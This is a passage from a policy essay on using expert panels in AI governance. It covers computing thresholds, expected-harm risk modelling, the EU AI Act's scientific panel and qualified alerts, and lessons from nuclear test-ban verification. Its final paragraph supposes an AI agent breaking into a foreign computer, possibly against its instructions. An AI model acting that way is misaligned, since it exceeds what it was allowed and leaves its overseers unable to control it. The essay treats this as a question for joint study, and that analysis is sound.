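The ozone technology panel got useful answers by asking whether a particular industry could manage without a particular chemical. AI policy has similar questions. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but does not specify which methods qualify. Bommasani suggests that experts work out which tests measure what they are meant to, what each costs to run, and where no good test exists. Legislators would still decide how much cost to impose on companies.

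An expert answer to such a question could go almost directly into a rule, so its salience would be high. It would also be fairly easy to check. The difficulty is choosing tests whose results are useful for policy. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably unable to help anyone build a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous. Righetti would first identify evidence that would convince a policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether novices could make such a weapon with a model's help, and then design practical tests based on it.

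Companies have much of the knowledge a narrow panel would need. Morse and colleagues would keep current industry employees off their main committee but allow up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. They would also let a council of companies comment on drafts. Pouget and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary, perhaps a safety institute, collect companies' test results, remove sensitive details and pass on the rest.

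These arrangements guard against bias better than the ozone panel, whose members came mostly from industry, but they would probably also yield less information. Firms already faced a limit when they lent the ozone panel good engineers, and that was why they did so. An AI developer that expects no limit has much less reason to lend its best staff, so a narrow panel is likely to work better after governments adopt a first rule than before.

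### Thresholds that trigger a duty

Governments could also agree in advance on a level of risk at which a duty begins. An assessment would then only have to report that a model had reached that level, and nobody would need to negotiate a new rule. Ministers planned something like this in Seoul in 2024 but have not agreed on any levels.

Scholefield and colleagues found that most treaty proposals set the threshold for oversight by the amount of computing used to train a model. Models trained with more computing tend to be more capable, and others can detect and measure that computing because it requires large numbers of chips from a few suppliers. The proposed thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. In the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, developers above the threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. A network of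 safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

A fixed computing threshold would soon be out of date. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If a model needs 10²⁵ operations today, an equally capable one would need about 10²⁴ in two years and 10²³ in four, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would not cover the later models.

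The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure could update such numbers without a new treaty, but it normally takes at least a year. In that time, the computing needed would fall to about a third. One proposal in the review is for governments to revise the threshold at least once a year, while other researchers recommend revising it every couple of months. An expert panel could recommend the new figure, as long as governments had agreed beforehand to be bound by a vote on it.

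The amount of computing is also only a rough guide to danger, and Bommasani uses it as an example of a question that divides researchers. Measuring the danger itself would be better, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), who held a workshop with 22 experts, find in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current thresholds rely on verbal descriptions or on what a model can do. Regulators cannot consistently apply a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, even though the concern is real. One method the paper reviews estimates how often people attempt an attack, how likely each attempt is to succeed and how much harm follows, and then how much AI changes each of these.

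Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt a certain attack 10 times a year, each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, and each success causes $500 million of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. A new model doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of success to 5 per cent, so the expected damage rises to $500 million. A rule against releasing any model that adds more than $300 million a year in expected damage would block this one. But if other experts put the new chance of success at 3 per cent, the model adds only $200 million and the company may release it.

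With a numerical threshold, governments argue about the inputs rather than about whether to act. This helps somewhat, because experts can test each input and governments can see which one they disagree about. But there is no agreed method yet for estimating the inputs. Jackson and colleagues note that benchmark scores indicate whether a capability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or what would happen if they did, and that experts struggle to give good estimates without data.

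An agreed trigger also differs from the known threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment because crossing the trigger does not automatically cause a loss. A developer that secretly trains a model above a legal limit may lose nothing unless somebody finds out and imposes a penalty. A clear number makes a violation easier to define and prove, but it does not remove the temptation to commit one.

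### A panel inside a binding law

The European Union has gone furthest in linking experts to enforcement. Article 68 of the AI Act establishes a scientific panel, whose members the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). Its 60 members serve for two years (The Brussels Times, *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*). The call for candidates asked for expertise in subjects such as model evaluation, cybersecurity and measuring computing power (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025).

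The panel's strongest power is the *qualified alert*, which works as follows under Articles 90 to 93 and 101 of the Act.

1. The panel sends the Commission's AI Office a reasoned alert. It can do so if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the stricter rules on systemic risk.
2. The Commission informs a board of member states and decides whether to investigate.
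3. It can demand documents from the developer, and it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
4. If the tests raise serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market.
5. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

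The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer if the panel needs it for its work. The people who write the international reports have no such power.

According to the regulatory news service MLex, the Commission planned in mid-2025 to start acting on alerts a year before its enforcement powers began. But it did not appoint the panel until two months before those powers began.

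The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some requests went to developers, including makers of some of the most advanced models, and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, though it describes the 30 replies as about safety and security.

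Neither account mentions an alert from the panel, so the Commission seems to have acted on its own initiative. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has said that the Commission draws on the panel's recommendations. It is too early to say whether the design works, because the panel held only its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

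The design has a clear advantage because it does not need American or Chinese recognition. A developer that wants to sell in the EU must answer the Commission, whatever its own government thinks of the experts. The law already exists and companies accept it by entering the market, so an alert only has to persuade the Commission.

This design has less legitimacy outside Europe because the Commission alone chose the members. The American government could portray an alert about an American model as a trade barrier, as it did with the EU's ban on hormones in beef. The Commission might also ignore an alert to avoid such a dispute, since the Act allows but does not require it to investigate.

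### Rivals on the same panel

None of these designs would by itself bring American and Chinese experts to a finding that both governments trust. The closest precedent is a Cold War meeting in Geneva in July and August 1958, where experts from four Western and four communist countries studied whether outsiders could detect secret nuclear tests. Their governments had not agreed to ban tests and asked them only whether a ban could be policed.

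They agreed in under two months that about 170 land stations and 10 ships, backed by on-site inspections, could detect and identify underground explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The next day, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban, and talks began that October.

The finding about underground tests relied heavily on a single American explosion. The United States carried out more that autumn, and in January 1959 its negotiators reported that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had believed, so the same network would be reliable only above about 20 kilotons. The Soviet side at first refused to discuss the new data and suspected the Americans of looking for a way out. The data were genuine, but they suited American officials and scientists who opposed a ban. Another joint group of experts failed to settle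 the matter at the end of 1959. In 1963 the two countries and Britain banned tests everywhere except underground, where detection was hardest.

A later group had more success by working for longer and promising less. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War, to design a worldwide exchange of seismic data. At first, no negotiations on a complete test ban depended on its work. The group ran large trials in 1984 and 1991 and began another in 1995, in which countries sent real measurements to shared data centres and found out what went wrong. When governments negotiated a complete ban between 1994 and 1996, much of the technical design for seismic monitoring was ready.

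The monitoring network has since detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. The experts made a ban easier to verify, but governments still decided whether to accept one. The treaty has not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

The precedent suggests that rivals can write a credible report together if the question is narrow and technical, and that they should agree in advance how new evidence will change the findings. In 1959 the same correction would have looked less like a political manoeuvre if both sides had expected a review on a fixed date. Agreeing in advance matters even more for AI, where new evidence arrives every few months.

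AI is harder in other ways. Instruments in other countries can detect an underground explosion, but training a model sends out no such signal. Ho and colleagues think the need for large amounts of computing may make big projects easier to track, though they warn that talks on verification are always difficult and often fail. Governments controlled the bombs and the test data, while private companies know most about frontier models and would not want to show a rival country how they test their models. The seismologists also had nearly 20 years to prepare, which AI negotiators are unlikely to get.

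A joint group could study a question raised by the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026. Both governments would need a way to tell whether an AI agent that broke into a foreign computer was following instructions or acting against them. Experts could study this with staged incidents, much as the seismologists used data trials. This would reveal much less about how either country builds its models than a joint study of capabilities would.
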